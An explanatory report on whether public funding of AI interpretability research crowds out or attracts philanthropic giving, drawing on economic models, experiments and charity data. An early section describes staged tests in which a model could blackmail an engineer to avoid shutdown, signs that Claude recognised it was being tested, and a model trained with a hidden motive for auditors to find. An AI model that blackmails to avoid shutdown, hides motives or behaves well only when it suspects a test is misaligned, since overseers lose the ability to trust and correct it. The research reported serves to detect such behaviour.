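# Does government funding of AI interpretability research attract or displace philanthropic funding of AI safety?

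## Interpretability research and who pays for it

Interpretability research explains an AI system's behaviour, mainly by studying its internal computations. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Technology companies do much of the interpretability research. Philanthropic donors paid for a good part of the early work outside the companies. Governments now fund some of it too, through the AI Forge programme in the United States and the Alignment Project in the United Kingdom. When governments start funding a field that donors already support, the donors may give more, give less, or move their money elsewhere.

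### What the research does

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns words into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result back into words. Training automatically adjusts the billions of numerical settings that control this arithmetic, so the engineers who built a model often cannot say why it gave one answer and not another.

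A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, and many interpretability methods are attempts to read them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, presents one such method in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Researchers start with three copies of a model. The first is left unchanged and supplies activations. The second, the describer, receives an activation and writes a text description of it. The third, the rebuilder, receives only that description and produces a reconstruction of the original numbers. Training adjusts the describer and the rebuilder to make the reconstruction closer to the original. A description that allows a close match must carry real information about the numbers, but a close match does not guarantee that every word of the description is true.

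When Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet, descriptions of its activations mentioned "rabbit", the closing rhyme, before Claude wrote it. The results that matter more for safety come from staged tests, in which developers put a model in an invented situation, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, and record its choice. Good behaviour in these tests proves little if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. In runs where Claude's own output expressed no such suspicion, the descriptions of its activations included lines like "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Signs that Claude suspected a test appeared 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding and on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of the time in ordinary customer use.

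Anthropic also tried the method on a model that its researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. An auditor who had the descriptions found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without them, but still failed in most attempts. The descriptions also contain errors, including made-up claims about the text given to the model, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

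### What it costs

Salaries are one large expense in interpretability research. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, offered $300,000 to $1m per project in its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, for work lasting one to three years. That would pay for a small team of machine-learning researchers.

Computing is another cost. Researchers have to train two language models, the describer and the rebuilder, together using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The trained describer then produces hundreds of tokens, or word fragments, for each activation it reads. Anthropic considers this too expensive for reading all of a long transcript, or for large-scale monitoring of a model while it trains.

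Access to models is harder to buy. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the text that their leading models produce, but not the activations. Outside researchers therefore work mostly on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and Anthropic has released trained versions of its interpretability method for several of these. A university with a large grant can examine all of an open model's internals without learning anything directly about the newest Claude. Lack of access also limits independent verification, in which people whom a developer neither employs nor controls test its safety or interpretability claims. Funders can pay these people but cannot make a company give them access to its models.

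### Companies and their investors

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have in-house interpretability teams. Anthropic collects its papers on a website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the earliest date from December 2021. Both teams have recently moved away from the field's original ambition, a full account of how a network works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) announced Google DeepMind's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly make advanced AI safer. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so inspectors who read only the text will miss more.

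If companies concentrate on tools they can use soon, slower research depends more on universities and nonprofits, and therefore on the donors and governments that fund them. However, Anthropic's team is keeping some basic science in its programme.

Investors have also funded interpretability. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, raised $50m in April 2025, and its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the backers. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the firm raised another $150m in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25bn, from investors including Eric Schmidt. The $200m from these two rounds is not comparable to a grant, because investors expect a return and part of the money pays for products, but it is relevant to donors deciding whether interpretability still needs charity.

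Interpretability researchers in companies, nonprofits and universities work closely together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as FAR AI and EleutherAI, and universities including Harvard and MIT. A new funder may therefore compete for researchers whom an existing funder already supports.

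### Philanthropic donors

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest donor in AI safety. It advises wealthy donors and directs their giving, and interpretability is a small part of its work. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1bn in 2025 across all causes, including global health. More than $200m of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that is its largest funding partner. Its main recent call for technical safety work, in early 2025, was also broad, with roughly $40m planned across 21 research areas, including interpretability.

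Schmidt Sciences has a programme solely for interpretability, open to academics and nonprofits. The programme page, *AI Interpretability*, describes a contest between red teams and blue teams over how to detect deceptive output from language models. The blue teams have to find deceptive behaviour that nobody has pointed out to them beforehand. This guards against a familiar weakness in the field, where researchers find what is hidden in a model because they already know what to look for.

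### Governments

Four public bodies matter here.

- The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US agency that pays for basic research, mostly at universities. NSF's *Super Intelligence* gives its spending on AI as over $700m a year; the page's title follows an executive order of September 2026 that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".
- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military.
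- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates advanced models for the US Commerce Department.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models and funds research on making them safe.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, reported that the institute's priorities changed when it was first renamed. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the descriptions of AI Forge still call it CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as testing, security guidelines and voluntary standards. The list does not include grants to researchers, so CAISI matters to donors mainly as a partner of the agencies that do give grants.

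DARPA funded research in this area long before AI Forge. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, briefed prospective applicants on a new programme in August 2016, and the work ran for four years from May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that the programme was meant to help end users, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to act on a computer's recommendation or an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle. Eleven teams built systems that could explain their decisions, and another team studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. The evaluation plan compared people who performed a task with full, partial or no explanations, and people who used a conventional system that could not explain itself.

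Much of this differs from interpretability as the field now understands it. DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" because it wanted explanations that helped a user, and some of its teams inferred these from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Other teams examined the model's internals. One, led by Charles River Analytics, searched a network's internal representations for concepts that people would recognise, then added and removed those concepts to measure their effect on the network's operation. Researchers now run similar experiments. The programme is best seen as a partial forerunner of current interpretability research, which means that a government was paying for some of this work before most of the philanthropic money came.

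| Date | Who paid | What began |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | US government | DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ended in 2021 |
| December 2021 | Company | Anthropic's series of interpretability papers |
| 2023 | US government and donors | A joint programme of NSF and Open Philanthropy on safe machine learning |
| Early 2025 | Donor | Open Philanthropy's call across 21 areas of safety research |
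| April 2025 | Investors | Goodfire's $50m round |
| July 2025 | UK government, with companies and donors | The Alignment Project |
| From July 2025 | US government | A national AI plan that made interpretability a priority, then AI Forge |
| 2026 | Donor | Schmidt Sciences' pilot programme in interpretability |

These are the starting dates of programmes, and individual grants go back further. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety from the mid-2010s, and researchers at Google and OpenAI published interpretability work before Anthropic existed. Public and private money have overlapped for most of the field's history, so we cannot tell from the order in which funders arrived which was responding to the other.

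### Crowding out, crowding in and redeployment

Crowding out, or displacement, means that donors give less to a field because government gives more. Economists measure it as the fall in giving per extra public dollar. Crowding in means that donors give more because government does. If a government adds $10m to interpretability and a donor responds by cutting its own interpretability grants by $7m, crowding out is 70 cents on the dollar, and interpretability gains only $3m.

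What the donor does with the $7m matters just as much. If the donor withdraws it from interpretability in order to spend it on other safety work, which is called redeployment, safety philanthropy loses nothing and AI safety gains $10m. If the donor buys malaria nets with the money, or keeps it, AI safety gains only $3m. The table compares these outcomes with two others, showing changes in millions of dollars.

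| Donor's response to $10m of public money | Interpretability | Other AI safety work | AI safety in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Cuts $7m, spends it on other safety work | +3 | +7 | +10 |
| Cuts $7m, spends it outside AI safety | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Adds $2m to interpretability (crowding in) | +12 | 0 | +12 |

So a study that covers only interpretability would show 70% displacement in both the second and third rows, although AI safety loses $7m in one and nothing in the other.

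Additionality is the work that would not have happened without a grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, an appeal from a platform that lets chosen individuals give away donors' money, says that $143,000 in August 2023 provided the initial funding for Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Everything Timaeus did with that money was additional if nobody else would have paid, but if another donor would have stepped in a month later, the grant only let the work start a month earlier. Grant records rarely show which was the case.

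### The donor's question

When a government starts funding interpretability research, a donor that already funds it can leave the field to the government, co-fund projects, or move to work that governments neglect. The right choice depends on how much the donor's next dollar would add in each case, which depends on what governments, companies and other donors would do if the donor held back.

The effect of public funding on philanthropy is the difference between what donors give and what they would have given without it, so their past giving is a poor guide. If a donor gave $20m last year, would have given $30m this year without a new public programme, and instead gives $23m, the programme has displaced $7m even though the donor's giving rose by $3m.

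Government and philanthropic spending can rise together without either influencing the other, because both respond to the same rapid advances in AI. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from joint growth alone that public money attracts donations. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants to rise from $400m in 2025 to $1bn in 2026, while public programmes were also starting up. Berger gives reasons for growth that have little to do with those programmes. Good Ventures wants to give faster, and the AI boom is likely to create new donors. Since a few large donors supply most of the money, one foundation's change of plan can also obscure any general pattern.

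Most public programmes fund alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) or AI security broadly, with interpretability as one part. The UK AI Security Institute describes the Alignment Project as a fund of over £27m for alignment research in general, and DARPA lists interpretability as one of three research areas in AI Forge, alongside control of AI systems and their robustness to attack. A donor who reacts to a programme's total budget can therefore leave interpretability with less money than before. If a $10m programme divides its money equally among three areas, interpretability receives about $3.3m. If a donor then withdraws $7m from interpretability, believing that the government is funding it adequately, the field has about $3.7m less than it had.

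## What economic theory predicts when government starts to pay

Since the early 1980s, economists have tried to work out how much a donor will cut its giving when government starts to pay for the same cause. Their answers range from withdrawing completely to giving more. The donor's response depends largely on whether its taxes help fund the public grant, whether it cares who gives, and whether public and private money buy the same thing.

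### Giving as a public good

In economics, a public good benefits everyone who values it, no matter who paid for it. A published interpretability method comes close, since anyone who wants safer AI gains from it whether a foundation or a government agency paid the researchers. *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* (Warr, 1982), *A Positive Model of Private Charity and Public Transfers* (Roberts, 1984) and *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) all model charity as giving to a public good. Donors in these models care only about how much money they keep for other uses and how much the cause receives in total.

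Suppose a donor has income w and gives g to a cause, while everyone else, including the government, gives H. The donor keeps w − g and the cause receives g + H. These amounts always add up to w + H, which Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie call the donor's social income in *Why Do People Give?* (2014). The donor decides only how to divide that sum. If the government taxes the donor $1 and spends it on the cause, the donor's income falls by $1, H rises by $1, and the sum stays the same. The donor therefore wants the cause to receive the same total as before and gives $1 less, so crowding out is complete.

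Roberts shows that the same result holds with several donors. Each donor cuts its gift by its own tax bill, and the cuts together equal the public grant, even if the donors have different tastes and pay different tax rates.

The theorem has limits. Warr finds that once public spending has driven private giving to zero, further public spending adds to the total, because a gift cannot fall below zero. A tax on people who were giving nothing also adds to the total, because they have no gift to cut. In *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this literature, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) stress that the theorem covers only people who give, and only changes that leave the same people giving. Most of the taxpayers who pay for AI Forge have presumably never donated to interpretability, so nearly all of its money falls outside the theorem.

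Another difficulty is that donors support more than one cause. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that moving income between givers leaves the total unchanged, but added that the proof does not extend directly to two or more public goods. Later work described by Faias and colleagues found that the result can still hold if some donors link the causes by funding more than one. Suppose one donor funds only interpretability, another funds only model testing, and a third funds both. If income moves from the first donor to the second, the third can shift money from testing to interpretability, leaving both totals unchanged. A broad donor such as Coefficient Giving could provide this link in AI safety.

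Roberts also describes a case from the Great Depression. Private spending on poor relief in 120 American urban areas rose from $11m in 1930 to $72m in 1932, then fell to $15m by 1935, in 1929 dollars. Public relief more than tripled between 1932 and 1935, to over $1bn. One large New York charity, the Association for Improving the Condition of the Poor, spent 54% of its budget on direct relief in 1932 and 29% in 1938. It handed many families over to public relief departments and saw a chance to expand its health work, an example of redeployment. By 1938 its donors were also giving only about 30% of what they gave in 1932.

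Another explanation is that the Depression had made donors poorer. Roberts answers that in the slump of 1890–94, when public relief in New York grew by only 15%, the same charity's spending quadrupled. The comparison is suggestive, but the two slumps were 40 years apart and differed in many other ways. The theory is also unusually likely to hold for relief, because a family can spend a dollar from the city exactly as it would spend one from a charity, whereas research grants are rarely so interchangeable.

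### A foundation with $100m

Consider a foundation with a budget W. It gives g to interpretability and spends the rest, W − g, on everything else it cares about. The government gives interpretability a grant T. The foundation chooses g to make its utility, a numerical measure of how much it values the outcome, as large as possible:

a·ln(g + T) + (1 − a)·ln(W − g)

The logarithms build in diminishing returns, so the first million dollars in either use is worth more than the tenth. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much interpretability matters to the foundation. At the best choice of g, the last dollar is worth the same in both uses:

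a/(g + T) = (1 − a)/(W − g)

This rearranges to g = aW − (1 − a)T.

Let W be $100m and a be 0.3. With no public grant, the foundation gives interpretability $30m. With a public grant of $10m, it gives $23m and interpretability receives $33m in total. The foundation withdraws $7m, so crowding out is 70 cents on the dollar. It doesn't withdraw the full $10m because the grant has, in effect, made it richer. It now has $110m of social income to divide, and 30% of that is $33m.

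If the government instead raises the whole $10m by taxing the foundation, W falls to $90m. The foundation then gives $20m and the total stays at $30m, which is the complete crowding out that the 1980s models predict.

The untaxed case fits a real foundation much better. An endowment does not shrink when Congress funds a research programme, and the cost falls on taxpayers in general. Even a donor who paid one ten-thousandth of all federal tax would bear only $1,000 of a $10m grant.

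Without the tax, the foundation cuts its interpretability funding by 1 − a dollars for each public dollar, where a is also the share of its budget that it would give to interpretability if the government gave nothing. A foundation that would give interpretability 90% of its budget cuts 10 cents per public dollar, while one that would give 2% cuts 98 cents. The biggest AI safety donors fund many causes, so this model predicts that they will cut their interpretability funding by most of what government adds, up to the amount they were giving.

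The formula combines everything else the foundation funds into one category, so it cannot show how much of the withdrawn money stays in AI safety.

Total cuts are also larger when several donors fund the same field. If five foundations like this one support interpretability, each responds to the public grant and to what the other four give. Solving the five equations together shows that a $10m grant raises the field's total by only about $0.8m.

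### Warm glow

Some economists soon decided that this model of giving was too simple. Bernheim (1986) argued that it has "untenable implications" if people value their gifts only for the effect on the total. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that, under the model, the share of people who give should shrink towards zero as the economy grows, which plainly does not happen.

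*Giving with Impure Altruism* (Andreoni 1989) proposed an alternative in which donors also get a "warm glow" from their own gifts. A government dollar helps the cause but gives the donor no glow, so it is an imperfect replacement for the donor's own dollar. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni 1990) added guilt, sympathy and social pressure to the possible motives, and concluded that crowding out would be incomplete.

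To put this into the foundation example, split the 0.3 weight on interpretability into 0.25 for the field's total funding and 0.05 for the foundation's own gift:

0.25·ln(g + T) + 0.05·ln g + 0.7·ln(W − g)

The foundation still gives $30m when there is no public grant. When the government adds $10m without taxing the foundation, the foundation now gives $24.5m, a cut of about 55 cents per public dollar, compared with 70 cents before. If the foundation pays the whole tax, it gives $21.6m, a cut of 84 cents per public dollar.

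The two models' predictions diverge further as public funding grows. A foundation that cares only about the total stops giving to interpretability once the public grant reaches about $43m. A foundation that also gets a warm glow from giving still gives $12.5m when the grant is $50m. Another $10m of public money would displace only about $1.1m of that gift, because by then the foundation values it mostly for the act of giving.

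Institutional motives can influence a foundation's giving in the same way that feelings influence an individual donor's. Trustees may want a programme that carries the founder's name. Staff may want to keep using their expertise or to influence which questions researchers study. These motives would probably make a foundation slower to leave a field than the public-goods model implies.

Crowding out also depends on the number of donors. *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior* (Ribar and Wilhelm, 2002) examines the warm-glow model as that number grows without limit. Each additional donor offsets part of whatever funding increase the others have left in place, which pushes crowding out towards 100%. But a larger total also makes each donor care less about adding to it, so warm glow becomes the main reason to give, which pushes crowding out towards zero. Ribar and Wilhelm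 show that the second effect is stronger under fairly weak conditions, and that partial crowding out would require a coincidence. Their result is meant for charities with very many donors. Interpretability has only a few large ones, so partial crowding out is entirely possible there, and a finding of no crowding out at a big relief charity would be weak evidence about Schmidt Sciences.

### When public money makes private money more useful

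Public and private dollars often buy different things, although the formulas so far have added g and T together as if they bought the same thing. An agency might pay for tools that help military operators while a foundation pays for basic science about how networks store concepts. If the foundation values the two separately, its utility is 0.3·ln g + b·ln T + 0.7·ln(W − g), where b is the weight it puts on the public work. A bigger public grant makes the foundation better off but does not change the value of its own next dollar, so it still gives $30m and there is no crowding out.

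Crowding in requires public money to raise the value of the donor's next dollar. A simple way to write this is to let the weight on the foundation's own grants grow with T:

(0.3 + 0.005T)·ln g + 0.7·ln(W − g)

A $10m public grant now raises the foundation's giving from $30m to $33.3m. The 0.005 is arbitrary, and a larger value would produce more crowding in. This table compares the foundation's response to the same $10m grant under each assumption, in millions of dollars.

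| Assumption | Foundation gives | Interpretability receives | Change in giving per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the total, pays no tax | 23.0 | 33.0 | −70 cents |
| Cares only about the total, pays all the tax | 20.0 | 30.0 | −100 cents |
| Warm glow, pays no tax | 24.5 | 34.5 | −55 cents |
| Warm glow, pays all the tax | 21.6 | 31.6 | −84 cents |
| Values public and private work separately, pays no tax | 30.0 | 40.0 | 0 |
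| Public money makes its own grants more useful, pays no tax | 33.3 | 43.3 | +33 cents |

Shared computing is probably the clearest example of public spending that could attract donations. A university team that can pay salaries but has too few processors cannot train the pair of models that Anthropic's description method needs. If a government supplies the processors, a donor's salary grant pays for experiments that the team could not have run before. However, a donor who was already paying for the team's computing could withdraw that money, so the same programme could attract one donor and displace another.

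Public grants can also affect philanthropy by training students, but this takes longer. A grant to a university laboratory can support doctoral students who some years later staff the nonprofits that donors fund. A study that compared giving in the years just before and after the grant would miss this effect.

Government grants can also attract donations when a project has large fixed costs. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, describes projects that no single donor can afford to start. Suppose a laboratory needs $5m before it can do anything, and three donors would each give at most $2m. If each expects the others not to give, none will, because $2m alone achieves nothing. With a $3m government grant, one donor could provide the rest. A $5m grant would cover the whole fixed cost and leave no gap for donors to fill. Whether a grant attracts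 or replaces donations therefore depends partly on its size relative to the fixed cost.

A public grant can also signal quality. Donors often know less about a research group than the group does, and every group has a reason to describe its work favourably. If expert reviewers at an agency choose a group, a donor without technical staff learns something it could not easily have found out. Heutel (2012), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, reasoned that the signal should matter most for young charities, which donors know least about, and found that pattern in American nonprofits' tax returns.

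In interpretability, the signal should most influence donors who are new to the field, including people who recently became rich from the AI boom. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences run their own calls for proposals, so they have less to learn from an agency's choice. Donors also learn only about the qualities the agency's reviewers were looking for. If DARPA picks a team because its work would help the military, a donor learns that the team is competent, but not that its work will make advanced AI safer.

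Renewal risk, the chance that a funder will not renew a programme its grantees were counting on, also makes public money a poorer substitute for philanthropic money. A donor who doubts that a government grant will last may keep supporting the team that receives it.

### Scarce researchers

Even if donors do not change their giving, a public programme can reduce the amount of work that their money buys. Interpretability research needs people with specialised training, and more money cannot immediately increase their number, so part of any new funding goes into higher pay.

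The elasticity of labour supply is the percentage by which the number of available researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. Suppose it is 0.5 and all spending in the field goes on pay. Total spending is then pay per person multiplied by the number of people, so for small changes the percentage increase in spending is roughly the sum of the percentage increases in pay and staff. If spending rises by 10% and pay rises by p, then p + 0.5p = 10%. Pay rises by about 6.7% and staff by about 3.3%, so about two thirds of the new money goes to higher pay.

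If pay rises 6.7%, the foundation that gives $30m can support about 6% fewer researchers. Records of its giving would show no crowding out, even though the government had in effect hired away some of the researchers it had funded. If the foundation added $2m to keep a team together, the records would show crowding in, even though the team did no more work than before.

The elasticity of 0.5 is an assumption, and it should rise over time as students finish their training. At an elasticity of 2, pay would rise about 3.3% and staff about 6.7%. New staff may also come from other AI safety work, in which case interpretability grows partly by shrinking those other areas. But the 10% increase is relative to everything that employers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spend on these researchers. A $10m public programme would be a small fraction of that total, and would probably raise pay much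 less than the example suggests.

### When government holds back

Philanthropic funding can also displace government funding. An agency that expects a foundation to pay for interpretability research has a reason to spend its own budget on something else.

In this example, the government has the same preferences as the foundation and a budget of $100m, and the original formula applies, in which only the total matters. If the two decide at the same time and each correctly expects the other's choice, each gives about $17.6m and interpretability receives $35.3m. If the government instead decides first, knowing that the foundation will cut 70 cents for each public dollar, an extra public dollar adds only 30 cents to the field, which is too little to justify the cost. The government therefore gives nothing, the foundation gives $30m, and interpretability receives 15% less than when they decide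 at the same time. If the foundation could commit first, it would give nothing and leave the government to fund the field alone.

A matching condition, under which one funder pays only if another does, can prevent this withdrawal. For each dollar one funder takes back, the field also loses some of the other's money. Warr noted in 1982 that public action could raise the total if it changed donors' incentives for each additional dollar, which a match does. Faias and colleagues report a later proof that small matching grants make everyone better off if everyone is already contributing.

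Governments may not behave this strategically. An agency's staff may know little about a foundation's plans, and Barbieri and Malueg show that when givers lack information about one another, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. Heutel found no evidence that private donations affect government grants. Roberts, writing about poor relief, predicted that governments would spend more than donors wanted, because politicians also seek the support of recipients. Interpretability researchers are a tiny group of voters, so that pressure is likely to be weak in their case.

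### What would distinguish the models

A finding of partial crowding out would be little help in telling whether donors care only about the total or also have a warm glow. In the example, an untaxed foundation that cares only about the total cuts 70 cents and one with a warm glow cuts 55, so a measured figure of 60 could fit either. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues similarly argue that experiments finding partial crowding out are weak evidence for the warm-glow model, because Andreoni designed it to produce that result. They propose measuring crowding out at a low and a high level of giving by others. If donors have a warm glow, it should fall as others give more, and in their experiment it fell from 97% to 82%. For interpretability, the same test would compare how donors respond to the first few million dollars of public money with how they respond once government is a major funder.

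If a foundation cares only about the field's total funding, the field receives $33m whether the foundation's own budget rises by $10m or the government makes a $10m grant. If the foundation also values its own giving (a "warm glow"), the field receives $33m after the budget rise and $34.5m after the public grant. Donors' wealth and public budgets are now rising together, so to compare the two effects an analyst would need a case in which only one of them changed.

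Andreoni and Abigail Payne argued in 2003 that a charity with a new public grant puts less effort into raising money, so private gifts may fall even if donors are still willing to give. Foundations' application records could distinguish this from donors withdrawing. If a foundation turned down a laboratory because government was already paying, the donor withdrew, but if the laboratory never applied, the donor may have been as willing to give as before.

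One could test for crowding in by comparing later donations to teams that narrowly won public support with donations to teams that narrowly missed it. If public support signals quality, it should attract donors soon after the announcement, particularly to young groups, whereas shared computing should attract them only once researchers can use the machines. Data on salaries and headcounts would show whether extra money had paid for more research or only raised researchers' pay. Testing the strategic account requires evidence from government, such as budget papers in which an agency gives a foundation's plans as its reason for spending less.

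Interpretability has too few large donors for any of these tests to give a precise answer. The reasons a foundation wrote down when it renewed, cut or refused a grant may therefore be more informative than the totals, especially if the foundation mentioned public funding and said where the money went instead.

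## How givers respond to public grants in experiments and donation records

Economists have tested the theory in laboratory experiments with students and in the accounts of thousands of charities. When students know that a tax has already paid part of their gift, they usually cut the rest by most of that amount. Donors to real charities seem to react much less, but some charities that win public grants put less effort into fundraising, and the donations they receive fall anyway.

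### Giving in the laboratory

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, put 108 economics students into groups of three. Each player received seven tokens and chose how many to put into a fund that benefited the whole group. A selfish player did best by putting in three tokens if the other two did the same, and each player then earned 61 cents. If all three put in six, each earned $1.09.

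In some groups, a tax automatically put two of each player's tokens into the fund, and the player chose how many of the other five to add. If crowding out were complete, taxed and untaxed players would contribute the same total. Untaxed players contributed 2.78 tokens on average, and taxed players contributed 3.35, including the tax. The two-token tax therefore raised the average contribution by only 0.57 tokens, so it displaced voluntary giving equal to about 71% of its value. In the last round that each group played together, displacement rose to 84%.

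Part of the 0.57-token difference arises simply because taxed players could not contribute less than two tokens. Untaxed players chose zero or one about 16% of the time, and raising those choices to two would lift their average by about 0.25 tokens. But taxed players also contributed four or more tokens in 39% of their choices, compared with 26% for untaxed players, which the minimum cannot directly explain. Andreoni suggests that the tax reassured generous players, because each knew that the others would have to contribute something.

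Andreoni's result is not very stable. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004) repeated his set-up in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis* and found almost complete crowding out.

Giving tokens that benefit two other students is also a poor substitute for donating to a cause. In *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) let each subject choose a real charity from a list and divide money with it. They varied how much the subject and the charity started with. They also varied whether subjects saw only these amounts or were told that the charity's money came from a tax on their own.

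*Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, an IZA review by the economists Julia Bredtmann and Fernanda Martínez Flores, reports that crowding out in experiments of this kind was small when subjects could not see where the charity's money came from, and complete when they knew it came from a tax on them.

The description did not change the final amounts that subjects could choose between, so someone who cared only about how much they and the charity ended up with would have given the same amount in both cases. The most likely explanation is that people who knew about the tax counted it as a gift they had already made, while the others saw the charity's money as part of the setup.

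Subjects in the experiments either saw only the starting amounts or faced a tax. A foundation deciding how to respond to AI Forge knows about the public money but has paid almost none of it. The experiments therefore do not directly estimate how a well-informed donor who has not paid the tax would respond, and the figure of 100% probably overstates that donor's response.

In another experiment in IZA's review, subjects had $10 to share with a charity, and for every dollar they gave, the experimenters gave a dollar less. The charity received the same amount whatever the subjects did, yet they gave away about 20% of their money. This is good evidence that individuals get a warm glow from giving. Foundation staff have to justify their grants to trustees, so they may be less willing to pay for something that would have happened anyway.

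### When donors and governments respond to the same need

After a hurricane, donors and governments both give more to the Red Cross. An economist who only compared the two amounts would conclude that public grants attract donations, even if neither had influenced the other. The same problem arises in AI safety, where public and private funding are growing together.

One remedy is an instrumental variable, something that changes the size of public grants and affects donations only through those grants. Economists use it to predict each charity's grants, then check whether donations change with the predicted amounts. The method fails if the instrument affects donations in any other way, and its estimates are imprecise if the instrument predicts grants poorly.

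Andreoni and Payne, in *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?*, applied this method to the tax returns of 233 arts organisations and 534 social service charities in the United States. In a simple comparison, an extra $1,000 in public grants was associated with slightly more spending on fundraising, $13 in the arts and $7 in social services. But when they used medical research grants to universities in each charity's state as an instrument, an extra $1,000 in public grants reduced fundraising spending by $265 in the arts and $54 in social services.

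Andreoni and Payne used these research grants as an instrument because they expected them to reflect how much federal money is available in a state for other purposes. They acknowledge that the grants may also indicate a more educated population, with more potential patrons of the arts. If so, the instrument could affect fundraising directly.

### Donors who give less and charities that ask for less

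A fall in fundraising matters only if it leads to a fall in donations. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, measured both, using tax returns from 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002. Most provided human services, housing or food. Their calculation combines three estimates:

- Each extra dollar of public grants reduced donations by about 76 cents.
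- Each extra dollar of public grants reduced fundraising spending by about 14 cents.
- Each dollar cut from fundraising reduced donations by about $5.64.

Multiplying the last two figures gives a loss of about 80 cents in donations for each public dollar from reduced fundraising alone. Donations fell by 76 cents in total, so donors' own reaction was an increase of about 4 cents, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The charity also saved the 14 cents it no longer spent on fundraising, so its net loss was about 62 cents.

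Andreoni and Payne used the seniority of a state's members of Congress to predict public grants, since senior members may have more influence over where federal money goes. In a simple comparison, each public dollar was associated with 2.5 cents more in donations. Using seniority to predict grants changed the estimate to a 76-cent fall, so needs that attract both grants and donations may have hidden a large effect. But seniority predicted grants only weakly, and greater seniority went with smaller grants, contrary to what one would first expect. The conventional 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 18 cents to $1.34 per public dollar.

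The estimate also changes with the choice of charities. The table shows the change in donations, in cents per public dollar.

| Charities in the sample | Total change | Due to less fundraising | Due to donors themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | −76 | −80 | +4 |
| Without crime and legal charities | −55 | −44 | −11 |
| With environmental charities added | −126 | −90 | −36 |
| With youth development charities added | −124 | −111 | −14 |

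A 2008 draft, *Crowding out Both Sides of the Philanthropy Market*, estimated total crowding out at 56% for almost 3,100 charities. The estimates are so imprecise that the differences between them could be due to chance. In every version, most of the fall in donations comes from reduced fundraising, so that finding is more reliable than the figure of 76 cents.

Andreoni explains that many charities set a target for the year and stop raising money when they reach it, even though raising more would cost little. A public grant brings them closer to the target, so they stop sooner. Managers often dislike fundraising, and rating organisations mark down charities that spend heavily on it.

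Canadian data support this explanation. Andreoni summarises a study he did with Payne of more than 13,000 charities, in which donations fell by nearly the full value of public grants. They attributed 64% of the fall to changes in fundraising. Direct donations from individuals rose after a grant, while income from events such as gala dinners fell.

### Evidence that grants attract donors

Heutel reached an apparently opposite conclusion from six years of tax returns from nearly 30,000 American charities. An extra dollar of government funding raised donations by 10 to 30 cents. The increase was larger for young charities, as expected if donors treat grants as a sign of quality, and disappeared for the oldest. Most of the main estimates narrowly failed even a lenient test of statistical significance.

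Heutel's instrument was the amount that people in each state received from Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled. Heutel used these payments as a proxy for how generous government was in that state, and adjusted for the possibility that generous voters both elect generous governments and give more to charity.

Heutel's result conflicts less with Andreoni and Payne's than it appears to, because he held fundraising constant and reduced fundraising was the main cause of the fall they found. The figure to compare with his 10 to 30 cents is therefore their 4-cent increase from donors themselves, not their total fall of 76 cents. Both results suggest that donors do not withdraw support from a charity because it has won a public grant.

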